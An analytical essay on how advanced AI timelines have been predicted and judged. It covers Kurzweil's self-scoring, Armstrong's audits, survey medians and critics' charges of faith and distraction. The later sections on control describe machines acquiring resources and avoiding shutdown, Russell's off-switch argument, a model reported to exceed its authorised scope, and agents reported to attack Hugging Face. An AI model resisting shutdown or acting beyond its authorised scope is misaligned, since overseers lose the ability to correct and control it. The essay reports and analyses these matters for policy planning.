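A ministry or union preparing for advanced AI needs some idea of how long it has. Forecasters have offered dates since the 1950s, but a prediction is testable only if it names a recognisable event and a deadline, and if someone other than the forecaster decides whether the event happened in time.

Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor meets this standard. They put up $20,000 in 2002, and the money will go with interest to a foundation of the winner's choice. Three judges each hold two-hour typed conversations with a computer and with three people. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human and rank at least as high for humanness as two of the three people. If no computer has done this by the end of 2029, Kapor wins. Few of Kurzweil's other predictions have a judge, so he has scored many of them himself.

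### How Kurzweil scored his own predictions

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that looked wrong. Kurzweil answered that *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contained 108 predictions for that year, of which 89 were entirely correct and another 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. By that count he was 94.4 percent accurate. By October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) was counting 147 predictions for the same year in the same book. He rated 115 as correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. His figure of 86 percent combines the first two groups. Nobody had numbered the predictions in 1999, so their total was also open to argument.

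Kurzweil defended the "essentially correct" category by saying that his predictions were for whole decades, not single years, and that his critics thought him wrong by decades or centuries. He reasons the same way about the bet. In a film he made, a computer character called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. If that happened, Kapor would win the money, but Kurzweil says his vision of the future would still be essentially correct.

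Kurzweil has a point about which of the two men would have understood the technology better. But using that comparison to score forecasts removes the deadline, even though he began forecasting because he had seen inventions fail through bad timing. The scoring rule also changes his total substantially, even if one accepts all his individual verdicts. He scores 78 percent if only the entirely correct predictions count, 86 percent with the essentially correct ones added, and 98 percent with the partially correct ones added as well.

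John Rennie, a former editor in chief of Scientific American, argued in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010) that most of Kurzweil's predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". In a 2005 talk, for example, Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be small enough to embed in clothing and the environment. Taken literally, the prediction was false. If he only meant that phones and other small devices would take over much of what computers did, that was already happening in 2005, and many people in his audience probably carried such a device.

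Rennie also found Kurzweil switching between strict and loose readings of his predictions. Kurzweil had predicted displays that project images onto the eye, and defended the prediction by pointing out that he had never said they would be common. But he had also predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common in 2009, and he insisted that they were, although according to a market survey they would make up only about 6 percent of the market outside memory chips by 2015.

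Rennie's complaint about originality is weaker. In 1990, Kurzweil made his most admired prediction, that ordinary people would use a worldwide network for information and business. Rennie replied that the French had been buying train tickets and exchanging messages on Minitel terminals since the 1980s. That makes Kurzweil's prediction less impressive, but it was still correct. A company that acted on it in 1990, when about two million people had internet access, could have done very well.

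### One prediction scored both ways

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would typically have "at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies", linked by a local network. He rated this as essentially correct, giving the example of a person at a desk with a phone, a camera, a music player, a wireless headset, a laptop and a printer. Each of these contains at least one processor, and he counted each of the two, four or eight cores in new chips as a computer. By that count the person has a dozen computers or soon will. A reader in 1999 would probably have counted only the laptop and perhaps the phone, and marked the prediction false.

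Changing the verdict on one prediction moves Kurzweil's score by only 0.7 percentage points, but the scorer must repeatedly choose how to read a prediction. For example, his claim that most portable computers would have no keyboard is true if cameras and music players count as portable computers and false if the phrase means laptops. If a fifth of his predictions are ambiguous in this way, the choice of reading can move his score by 20 points.

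Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to reduce this problem by having volunteers score the predictions instead of Kurzweil or his opponents. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he broke the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers online. Nine of them made 531 assessments, taking the statements in random order and rating them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Armstrong gave Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, but told the raters not to give him the benefit of the doubt. He asked them to consider how a reader in 1999 would have understood each statement and whether that reader could have profited from believing it.

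The nine raters judged 42 percent of the statements true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers, from the website Youtopia, was harsher, at 30 and 57 percent. Alex Knapp, who reviewed the same predictions for Forbes, also thought most were wrong, according to The New Atlantis. Armstrong had allowed two extra years, so lateness can explain little of the gap between these scores and Kurzweil's 86 percent. Most of the gap must come from how people interpreted the wording, how they divided up the list, and what they believed about the technology of the day.

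Armstrong's numbers have weaknesses too. The raters were volunteers from two internet forums, and one rated all 172 statements while another rated ten. Splitting the text into statements also gives credit for trivial claims. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. He was wrong about the intelligent roads but got a point for the local roads, so the pair scored 50 percent. Armstrong called him an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". The poor self-assessment is well supported, but it is harder to establish that his predictions were acceptable, because nobody had asked other people in 1999 to predict the same things.

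Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019, with 34 raters making 3,078 assessments of 105 statements. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* reports that he told the raters to take exact dates into account. A prediction of a pandemic "in 2018" would be false or weakly false, while "around 2018" would be true or weakly true. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12 percent were rated true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent undecided, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false. The predictions about virtual reality did especially badly. Kurzweil had expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images so good that people could not tell whether the caller was in the room.

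About two-fifths of the ten-year predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book held up, but only a quarter of the twenty-year ones did. The book also predicted advanced AI by 2029, a thirty-year forecast that he has kept since. Armstrong suggested checking later whether Kurzweil's predictions come true ten years late or take twice as long as he expects. Those corrections would move 2029 to 2039 or 2059. But a commenter on Armstrong's first set of results noticed that Kurzweil had expected too much of hardware and biology and had done much better on software, including speech recognition and machine translation. The 2029 forecast is mainly about software, so it may deserve more trust than his average score suggests.

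### Always twenty years away

Kurzweil is one of many people who have predicted when advanced AI will arrive. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster had given a range. Gaps of fifty years between the dates were common. The most common choice, made in about a third of the predictions, was 16 to 25 years after the forecast. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is near enough to make their work matter but far enough away that nobody will check the prediction during their careers.

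Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, but their data did not support it. They could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The two researchers had theoretical reasons to expect poor forecasts. Experts develop good judgement when they find out quickly whether they were right, and nobody who predicts human-level AI gets that feedback. They also distinguished "grind", work that needs only time and money, from insight. Project managers can estimate grind fairly well, but nobody knows how to predict when a mathematician will have a new idea. Forecasters who extrapolate computing power treat AI as pure grind, so they have to show that no new ideas are needed, and many did not.

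The paper's most quoted finding, that experts did no better than non-experts because their dates looked the same, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data contained no column for expertise. The researchers had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of an argument. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups, so the study partly compared people with themselves. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and said that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

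When Armstrong redid the figures with proper groups, 54 percent of predictions by people working specifically on human-level AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent of those by other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* cut the collection to 65 entries by removing duplicates and other unsuitable entries. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for people working on human-level AI and 2051 for other AI researchers. Public statements also gave dates roughly ten years earlier than surveys of similar people, as one would expect if people who think human-level AI will come soon are keener to announce their predictions.

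Early AI researchers may be famous for their optimism partly because the optimists were more likely to speak up. Six predictions made before 1980 gave unusually early dates for advanced AI. But Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, surveyed 63 researchers in the early 1970s, and they do not seem to have been much more optimistic than researchers in modern surveys, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*.

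Three of Kurzweil's predecessors made forecasts that can now be at least partly checked. The twentieth century ended without the ultraintelligent machine that Good had thought "more probable than not". Moravec's first date, before 2010, also failed, and his second, 2040, is still open. Vinge made the most careful forecast of the three. He knew of the complaint that AI enthusiasts had been promising success in thirty years for the past thirty years, so he named an earliest date, 2005, and a latest, 2030. He was right about the earliest date, and the latest is still four years away.

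This record should make anyone cautious, but it is biased against optimists. The fifteen predictions that had failed by 2012 all named early dates, because a forecast of 2060 cannot fail before then unless human-level AI arrives first. If it arrives in 2035, everyone who named an earlier year will have been wrong, but those who said 2090 will have been wrong by much more.

### The sceptics' record

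Sceptics have seldom named an event, a deadline and a judge either. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him. He protested that he had been describing the programs of the day, not making a forecast. Rennie disliked Kurzweil's use of the same defence, which relies on how a claim was worded. In 1979, long before AI's success alarmed him, Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, but Deep Blue could only play chess. American internet use also rose past the ceiling that Modis had predicted.

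More recent cautious forecasts have failed faster. When Epoch AI introduced the first FrontierMath problems in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao expected AI to need at least several years to solve the ones he had seen. Less than two years later, GPT-6 Astra had solved almost all of the harder set that Epoch had since added. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median answer was 2030 among AI experts and 2035 among "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

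In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. AI improves fastest on the kind of task that benchmarks test, so these results don't prove that the same experts are also underestimating progress in hospitals or housework. But they mean that assuming an expert's late date is no safer than assuming an enthusiast's early one.

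Some sceptics have accepted proper tests. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 to dampen what he saw as irrational exuberance. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) repeats his promise to review them every January for 32 years. But some of the events he chose are vague. He predicted that no robot before 2050 would understand people as a six-year-old does, and he and Kurzweil could easily disagree about whether a robot did. Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage is a better test. Marcus loses if AI can do eight of their ten tasks by the end of 2027, and a panel decides whether it can.

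### What the current forecasts are forecasts of

Forecasters still disagree by decades, sometimes about the same thing but often because they are predicting different things. People often quote two questions on the website Metaculus as forecasts of AGI. One is about "weakly general" AI, a single system that can pass a set of tests including a Turing test, school mathematics and an old Atari game. The other also requires a two-hour Turing test and a robot that can build a complicated model car from its instructions.

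In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when it would be possible to build machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

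The AI Futures Project, which became known for the scenario *AI 2027*, uses its own definition, AI that is at least as good as top experts at practically all mental work. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* (2026), Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, describes how his median date has changed.

| Forecasters | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes the "weakly general" tests | August 2028 |
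| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes the harder tests, including the model car | October 2032 |
| Lifland, November 2025 | AI matches top experts at practically all mental work | 2035 |
| AI Impacts' survey, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| The Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI beats strong professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2050 |
| AI Impacts' survey, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

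The dates span 88 years, and 69 of those years come from how AI Impacts worded its questions. Its survey asked researchers separately about automating tasks and automating occupations, and their answers were that far apart, even though occupations consist of tasks and the two should happen at about the same time. Quoting only one of the answers can make the profession look bold or timid. On Metaculus, adding a robot and a longer conversation to the criteria moves the date by four years.

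Lifland and the Institute's experts have fairly similar events in mind, but their medians are 15 years apart, so definitions do not explain the whole gap. They also expect different rates of progress. The Institute's figure assumes that AGI will come before 2100, and the panel's median estimate of the chance of that was 80 percent. Someone who held both views would give AGI a 40 percent chance by 2050.

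As of late 2026, separate AI systems can probably do most of what the "weakly general" question requires, even if no single system can, so part of the wait until the forecast date may be for somebody to organise the tests.

### Kurzweil's 2029 as it stands

Machines have passed the easier versions of the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had judges hold five-minute typed conversations with a person and a machine at once. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it was told to play a particular kind of character. Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years a machine would fool an average questioner 30 percent of the time after five minutes, so his date was roughly 25 years too early.

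Two hours with judges who know the weaknesses of language models is a much harder test. A machine has to stay consistent, remember what it said an hour ago, and avoid showing off. AI companies also train their products to say that they are machines, so somebody would have to prepare a system for the test. None of this looks impossible in three years, and Kurzweil now has a reasonable chance of winning. When he made the bet, most AI researchers would have given a far later date.

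The rest of Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is more doubtful. He expects the machine that passes the Turing test to surpass the best people in most fields, but current systems still fail at research tasks that a competent person finishes in days. Winning the bet would not confirm his method either, because he expected the program to come from brain scans and it did not.

### Why people still have to ask "when?"

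A person can accept all of this and still need an estimate, because it takes years to train a doctor, build a power station or set up an agency that can inspect AI systems, and this work can't wait until a machine passes a test. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, which was written by forecasters, makes this case. It says that they cannot confidently predict a specific year, but that AGI might be built soon and people should be prepared for that.

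A wrong date can also do damage. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later hospitals still need radiologists, and many cannot find enough. Anyone who had closed a training programme on his advice would have made the shortage worse. Rennie made the same point about Kurzweil, whose forecasts might have led readers to launch products in the 1990s that depended on self-driving cars.

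Someone deciding when to prepare for advanced AI needs to estimate the chance that it will arrive before the preparations are finished. Whether the most likely year is 2033 or 2036 hardly matters. Suppose an inspection agency takes six years to build, and being without one when it was needed would cost twenty times as much as building it. The agency is then worth starting now if the chance of needing it within six years is above 5 percent. A government that puts the chance at 20 percent should start, and one that puts it at 2 percent can wait.

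That is the critics' best reason for replacing single dates with probabilities. Muehlhauser (2012), who took the intelligence explosion seriously, claimed only a "substantial chance" of human-level AI before 2100 and refused to tell a detailed story about how it would come. A story gets less probable with every step added. If ten independent steps each have a 90 percent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is only about 35 percent.

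Probabilities also allow fairer scoring. A common method counts 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, then squares the difference between that number and the probability to get a penalty. Good's "more probable than not" gets a penalty of 0.36 if it meant 60 percent and 0.90 if it meant 95 percent. A forecaster who always said 50 percent would get 0.25. But a single event can't show whether a forecaster's probabilities are good, and "substantial chance" is too vague to score.

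Conditional forecasts make the reasoning easier to check, because a reader who disagrees can point to the assumption they think is wrong. By early 2026 METR's measure of task length had reached about twelve hours. Four more doublings would bring it to 192 hours, a little over a working month. If the length doubles every seven months, as it did on average between 2019 and 2025, agents will reach that level around the middle of 2028. If it doubles every four months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated for a closely related measure in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), they will reach it around the middle of 2027.

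Short-range forecasts like these also provide the feedback that Armstrong and Sotala found missing. Lifland's median was 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July and 2035 in November. He revised it partly because he had corrected errors in his group's model, and partly because of evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down. Forecasters should revise their estimates in this way, but a date that moves four years in seven months is a poor basis for planning.

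Officials can instead plan around early indicators, if they decide in advance how to respond to each one. For example, they could commission the two-hour Turing test every year, or agree to begin inspections once AI agents can reliably finish a month's work. A good indicator has to appear early enough to act on, and two years' warning is too short if the agency needed takes six years to build. It also has to keep working as AI improves. METR already considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

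## Whether forecasting treats a human choice as fate

A government that plans around probabilities and early indicators still treats advanced AI as something to prepare for, like the weather, rather than something to decide. Some critics object to this more than to any particular date. They say that the forecast is a matter of faith, that it presents people's decisions as inevitable, and that it distracts attention from nearer problems. Critics often treat these objections as one, but a forecast can be open to one without being open to the others. A scientific warning about an asteroid, for example, could still distract a government from a famine.

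### The comparison with religion

Many of Kurzweil's claims invite criticism. Fisher and Severini recount that he extends his law of acceleration back to the beginning of the universe, calls the singularity our "destiny", and expects intelligence to spread from Earth until it has "saturated" all matter and energy. He answered "Not yet" when someone asked him in a documentary whether God exists.

The critics they cite include the political philosopher John Gray, who regards much of the modern belief in progress as secular Christianity, and the essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn, who studied at a Bible college, lost her faith, and later recognised in Kurzweil's books much of what she had given up. O'Gieblyn sees strong resemblances, and possibly a direct historical link, between singularity enthusiasts and Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit who thought evolution was leading human minds towards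 a final union with God.

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci says the belief that people will upload their minds into machines comes from the Jewish and Christian apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture, and notes that other attitudes are common in Japan. But Geraci and Robinson mention the theologian Noreen Herzfeld's objection that the promised future conflicts with most of what Christianity means by transcendence.

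A belief's origin does not make it false. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists suspected him of bringing Genesis into cosmology. Radiation left over from the early universe later supported his theory. Geoffrey Hinton has said that he worries about AI partly because he is "mildly depressed", but his mood is not evidence about AI either way.

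Motives matter more when readers have to take someone's word for a claim. Kurzweil reportedly takes hundreds of food supplements a day in the hope of living until the singularity, so he may judge weak evidence for it generously. That is a good reason to check his estimate of the brain's speed, but once others have checked it, they learn nothing more about its accuracy from his hope of living for ever. Armstrong and Sotala also found no evidence in their data that such hopes shape forecasters' dates in general.

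In 2012, the logician Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors made a more careful version of the charge that doesn't depend on anybody's motives. They compared belief in an intelligence explosion with belief in miracles, since both concern momentous events that the believer has not seen. They found that neither logical proof nor evidence supported the belief, and called those who hold it "fideists", people who believe on faith, a label that would apply even if the explosion happened.

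Bringsjord and his colleagues rest much of their case on the claim that Chalmers's first premise, that people will build human-level AI, is not certain. That standard is too strict. It is reasonable to plan a road to a half-built bridge even though nobody can prove the bridge will open. Vinge replied that planners who cannot get certainty should consider several scenarios and watch for symptoms of each. Bringsjord and his colleagues had suggested one such symptom, a program that could write other programs from mathematical descriptions of simple functions. Language models now do this routinely. Although this is far from superintelligence, believers and doubters could evidently agree on what evidence would count.

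The charge of faith therefore fits Kurzweil's talk of destiny much better than it fits his bet with Kapor, which he can lose.

### Fisher and Severini on inevitability

In *There Is No A.I.*, Jaron Lanier (2023), a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, argues that people should think of AI as a tool, and as a kind of collaboration among everyone whose writing and pictures went into it. He worries that anyone who thinks of it as a new creature can easily forget that particular people chose its data and purpose and decided who would get paid. His advice about responsibility is good, but following it doesn't make the systems safe, because a tool can also do things its owner never intended.

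Fisher and Severini make the most detailed case against inevitability. They divide the debate into sceptics and "transformationalists", who believe that continued AI development will profoundly change society. Strong transformationalists consider the change certain. Besides Vinge and Kurzweil, they include Sam Altman, who described technological progress as "unstoppable" in 2021, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who became head of Microsoft AI. Weak transformationalists, such as Bostrom, consider the change likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible.

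Fisher and Severini suspect that confidence in the weak version comes from the strong one. Many of the experts in the surveys Bostrom used may have taken their expectations from writers like Kurzweil. Only 31 percent of those invited to the main survey replied, and about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences the organisers had run. This was a serious weakness in 2014, but AI Impacts has since surveyed far more researchers, all published at leading AI conferences, and their median date for automating every task was still around the middle of the century.

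According to Fisher and Severini, every view of AI's future has to answer three questions, and science cannot prove any of the answers:

- Can intelligence exist outside biology, and could people recognise it if they built it?
- How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict technology, and how much history should the prediction draw on?
- Will innovations arrive faster than the bottlenecks that hold them up?

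Fisher and Severini describe three possible worlds. In "stagnation", bottlenecks multiply faster than people can find ways around them. In the "steady-state" world, the two keep pace, and in the "singularity" world, each innovation makes the next one easier. Anyone who calls transformation inevitable has to be sure that machine intelligence is possible, that the patterns of history will persist, and that growth will stay exponential. They think such certainty has more to do with faith in technology than with science.

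The critics are right to object to certainty, but they ask too much of more modest forecasters. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion does not require history to have followed one curve since the Big Bang. Measurement can also partly answer the question about bottlenecks. Ho and Whitfill's rough estimates of the returns to AI research help show whether innovation can outpace its obstacles.

Fisher and Severini's most original claim, which builds on Vinge's point about rivalry, is that if human-level AI ever becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

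Whether believing that a race is unavoidable can cause one depends on what the competitors stand to gain. Suppose two companies can each race or go slowly. If both go slowly, each gains 10. If both race, each gains 4. If only one races, it gains 7 and the other gains nothing. A company then does better by going slowly if it thinks its rival is more than 57 percent likely to do the same. Two companies that trust each other to go slowly will do so, but they will race if somebody convinces them that a race is unavoidable.

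Now suppose that racing alone gains 12 instead of 7. A company then gains more by racing whatever its rival does, so changing people's beliefs about the future will not stop the race. The companies would need an enforceable agreement. Fisher and Severini's argument works in the first case but not the second, and nobody knows which is closer to the real AI industry.

Forecasters can still predict a trend that people create by their choices. Every driver makes choices, yet insurers predict the number of car accidents quite well. Moore's law was a product of choices too. Nordmann (2007) points out in *If and Then* that the computer industry used it as a road map, which made it self-fulfilling for decades. Because the engineers were all aiming at the same target, their choices made the trend more regular.

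Predicting what people will probably do does not show that they must do it. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, criticised a newspaper headline that there was "no stop-button" for the re-engineering of human beings. He objected that the article treated technology like a force of nature, when it depends on what societies pay for and what people adopt. A warning can also prevent what it predicts. Scientists predicted that chlorofluorocarbons would go on destroying the ozone layer, but the worst predictions did not come true because governments responded by agreeing in 1987 to cut production of these chemicals.

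### Near risks and far ones

Nordmann's main complaint is that people waste ethical concern, which he regards as scarce, on incredible futures. He describes an "if and then" pattern in which a sentence begins with a technology that might be possible and ends with a duty that seems urgent. For example, if science could ever conquer ageing, then withholding the cure might amount to murder. Some enthusiasts conclude that anyone who doubts the research today is already complicit in murder.

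Some warnings about the future work differently. Nordmann contrasts his examples with the statement that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if global warming continues. This warning leads people to ask whether the trend will continue and whether they can stop it, which are both questions about the present. The July 2026 statement by AI company researchers is similar because it does not assume that an explosion is coming.

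It is also hard to know which futures are not credible. Nordmann's *Singular Simplicity* (2008) ridiculed the idea that devices for reading brain signals would match the speed of speech by 2020. Enthusiasts had extrapolated that date from a rise from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. Nordmann answered that sending each bit took enormous concentration. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett et al., 2023) reported that an implant had turned a paralysed patient's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in normal conversation. The enthusiasts' date was wrong, but the technology Nordmann chose as his example of wishful thinking was useful to a patient 15 years later.

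In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), the philosopher Luciano Floridi describes two "Churches". Singularitarians believe that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it may well dominate humanity, and that people alive now must prevent it or make it benign. "AItheists" believe that computers can never think, so there is nothing to discuss. Floridi considers both mistaken and the first "irresponsibly distracting", a preoccupation of rich societies that forget about famine and poverty.

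Floridi promised to eat a plateful of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal in a Turing test competition called the Loebner Prize before 16 July 2018. None did. He was confident partly because nobody understood the brain well enough to engineer intelligence, but engineers have since made great progress without that understanding. His other argument, that the serious danger is people misusing technology, has held up better, because more capable machines give people more to misuse.

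In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Dennett feared that people would hand over authority to "clueless machines" that were not competent to use it. He pointed out that each step towards this makes sense. A satellite navigation system is better than a driver at keeping track of where the driver is, and a doctor who overrules a reliable diagnostic program may face a lawsuit. Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need if the machines failed. The sepsis tool that failed in hospitals is a good example of what worried him.

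Dennett presented this as a more pressing problem than superintelligence, but in both cases people give machines more control than they can safely take back. A rule that somebody must be able to check an AI system's decisions and switch it off would help with both problems.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson liked Kurzweil's ethics but disagreed with his timetable. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson (2008) explains that he was not going to spend his life worrying about the singularity because researchers would have to answer many easier questions before "How can we build a human-level AI?", and they didn't know how to answer those either. He also thought that a goal so far away might turn out to be the wrong one. He didn't mind if a few people devoted their lives to the subject, as others do to asteroid collisions, because that left everyone else free to work on war, disease and climate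 change. This is a better account of attention than Nordmann's, because societies can divide up their worries as they divide up other work.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres think the underlying problem is an ideology. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they trace the pursuit of human-level AI to a family of movements that includes singularitarianism, transhumanism (improving human beings with technology) and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. They connect these movements with twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the quest for a godlike machine diverts money and talent and harms workers and minorities.

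Gebru and Torres's history of these movements may explain why rich people pay for this research, but it can't show whether the research will succeed. Many engineers who work on AI have no interest in any of these movements. Gebru and Torres's stronger argument is about engineering, and it doesn't depend on what they say about eugenics. They argue that nobody can test a machine that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can list what it should and should not do. They would rather have systems built for defined purposes, which engineers can test.

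### What the evidence says about distraction

*Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a similar view from a House of Lords committee, which thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it would not rule out catastrophe.

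*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others about present harms such as discrimination, and others about benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. In all three experiments, people remained more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

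This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, but someone reading headlines in a survey can worry about two things at once, while a regulator has to divide a limited number of inspectors between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Institutions do make such trade-offs. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said that the institute would not focus on bias, although the institute was turning towards crime and national security rather than the singularity.

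Another version of the charge is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms by increasing hype and investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lays out this argument and questions each step. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rush of investment, and more investment need not make anyone neglect present harms.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public, and that people become more concerned when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about nearer harms.

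Near-term and long-term risks can also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI could make other great dangers worse. If automated propaganda destroyed trust in health agencies, for instance, a pandemic would kill more people. Work on propaganda would then reduce both kinds of risk, so nobody would have to choose between them. The charge that long-term risks draw money and staff away from near-term ones remains plausible but largely untested.

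### The question of control

Some of the people most worried about superintelligence care little for Kurzweil's dates. In a comment under Aaronson's post, Yudkowsky wrote that Moore's law was no use for predicting when AI would arrive, because nobody can time research breakthroughs. But he said this was not reassuring. Aaronson had guessed that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", and Yudkowsky accused him of mistaking his own ignorance of how to build it for knowledge that it was far away. Powered flight looked fifty years off or impossible both a hundred years and five years before it happened. In 2022 Aaronson took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

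Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Stuart Russell ask whether people could control machines more capable than themselves, whenever such machines arrive. Bostrom argues that even a machine with no hostility to people would have reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help it achieve almost any goal. Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which cannot do so if it is switched off. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he also answers people who say it is too early to worry, arguing that if astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work.

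Russell's proposed remedy is to make machines uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. If it acts without asking, the expected value is 2. If it first lets the owner decide whether to switch it off, and the owner knows which case is true, the expected value is 6, because the owner prevents the bad outcome. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch. A robot that is certain it is right would expect no gain from asking. The remedy works only if the owner knows better than the robot and the robot is uncertain about the right things, and neither is easy to guarantee.

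Some of the critics' objections apply to this question too. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, points out that recent predictions of doom still rest on Good and Bostrom's chain from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment (goals that conflict fatally with people's), so a reader who rejects the explosion can also reject the conclusion. But a system doesn't have to be superintelligent to do things that nobody has authorised. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Engineers can measure how often systems exceed their authorised scope and whether this is getting rarer.

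The question of control is worth asking even if the forecast dates are wrong, though the dates still matter because they determine how long people have to find an answer.

### Who applied the brakes in 2026

In an interview with John Horgan, Yudkowsky said he didn't see how any reasonable law could delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers (Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*). By 2023 he was calling for a worldwide halt to large training runs. The most powerful systems by then needed enormous data centres, which inspectors can find much more easily than a programmer with a laptop.

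In 2026 AI companies stopped some of their work. According to OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. After another incident in September, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models.

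In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for the whole industry to slow down. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress among them, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman, who had called progress "unstoppable" five years earlier, agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

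Contrary to the claim that nobody can stop AI development, these decisions show that people can, at least for a while. They are much weaker evidence that anybody will stop it for long. If the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles every four months, it grows by only about 8 percent in two weeks, so a two-week pause would hardly show on a chart. Anthropic also released a new leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei's essay appeared.

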